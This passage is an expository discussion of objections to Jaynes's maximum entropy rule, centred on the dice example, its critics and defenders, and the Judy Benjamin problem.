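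This is why the uniform prior over dice, which leaves the mean very uncertain, could not match maximum entropy exactly, and why Porta Mana's prior comes close only when it strongly favours nearly fair dice.

Defending Jaynes in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, Tribus and Motroni see no inconsistency. To them, "the expected value is 3.5" and "I have no reason to favour any face" mean the same thing, because both lead to equal probabilities. Friedman answers that both do so only for someone who already accepts Jaynes's rule, and that strong evidence for a mean of exactly 3.5 is clearly different from having no evidence. Gage and Hestenes, also defending Jaynes, point out that equal probabilities do imply an expected value of 3.5. Friedman agrees, but calls this a tentative estimate that someone can make without being sure it will survive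 further evidence.

The physicist Arthur Hobson found the conclusion reasonable, since a prediction made with certainty may turn out wrong if the data behind it were incomplete. Shimony replied persuasively that a die's centre of mass could be at any point inside it, and that moving it towards one face favours the opposite face. Someone who knew only the die's shape and spots would have to give probability zero to nearly all of these positions to be certain of an average of 3.5. This is hard to reconcile with Jaynes's demand that people acknowledge their ignorance.

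Learning only a range for the mean doesn't help. Friedman shows that the rule returns equal probabilities if the range includes 3.5, and otherwise uses the end of the range nearest to 3.5. To avoid the contradiction, one must be certain in advance that the range will include 3.5, and then the rule never changes the probabilities.

In 1986 Teddy Seidenfeld extended the objection to messages about conditional probabilities. As Grünwald and Halpern describe the result, under very weak conditions, enlarging the set of outcomes cannot make Bayes' rule agree with minimum discrimination information for messages like Judy's. Philip Dawid generalised the result considerably in 2001.

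Williamson (2009), in *Objective Bayesianism, Bayesian conditionalisation and voluntarism*, argues that the disagreement between maximum entropy and Bayesian conditioning counts against conditioning rather than maximum entropy. Uffink argues that whether the two methods conflict depends on how one turns data into constraints.

Another way to avoid the objections of Friedman, Shimony and Seidenfeld is to deny that a constraint has a prior probability. Grove and Halpern observe that van Fraassen treats the officer's message as an instruction to Judy to make her beliefs fit it. An instruction is neither true nor false, so she need not average over the instructions she might have received. But the officer in the story was trying to tell Judy something true. If she treats his message as a report, she can ask how likely he was to send it given what he knew, and then apply Bayes' rule.
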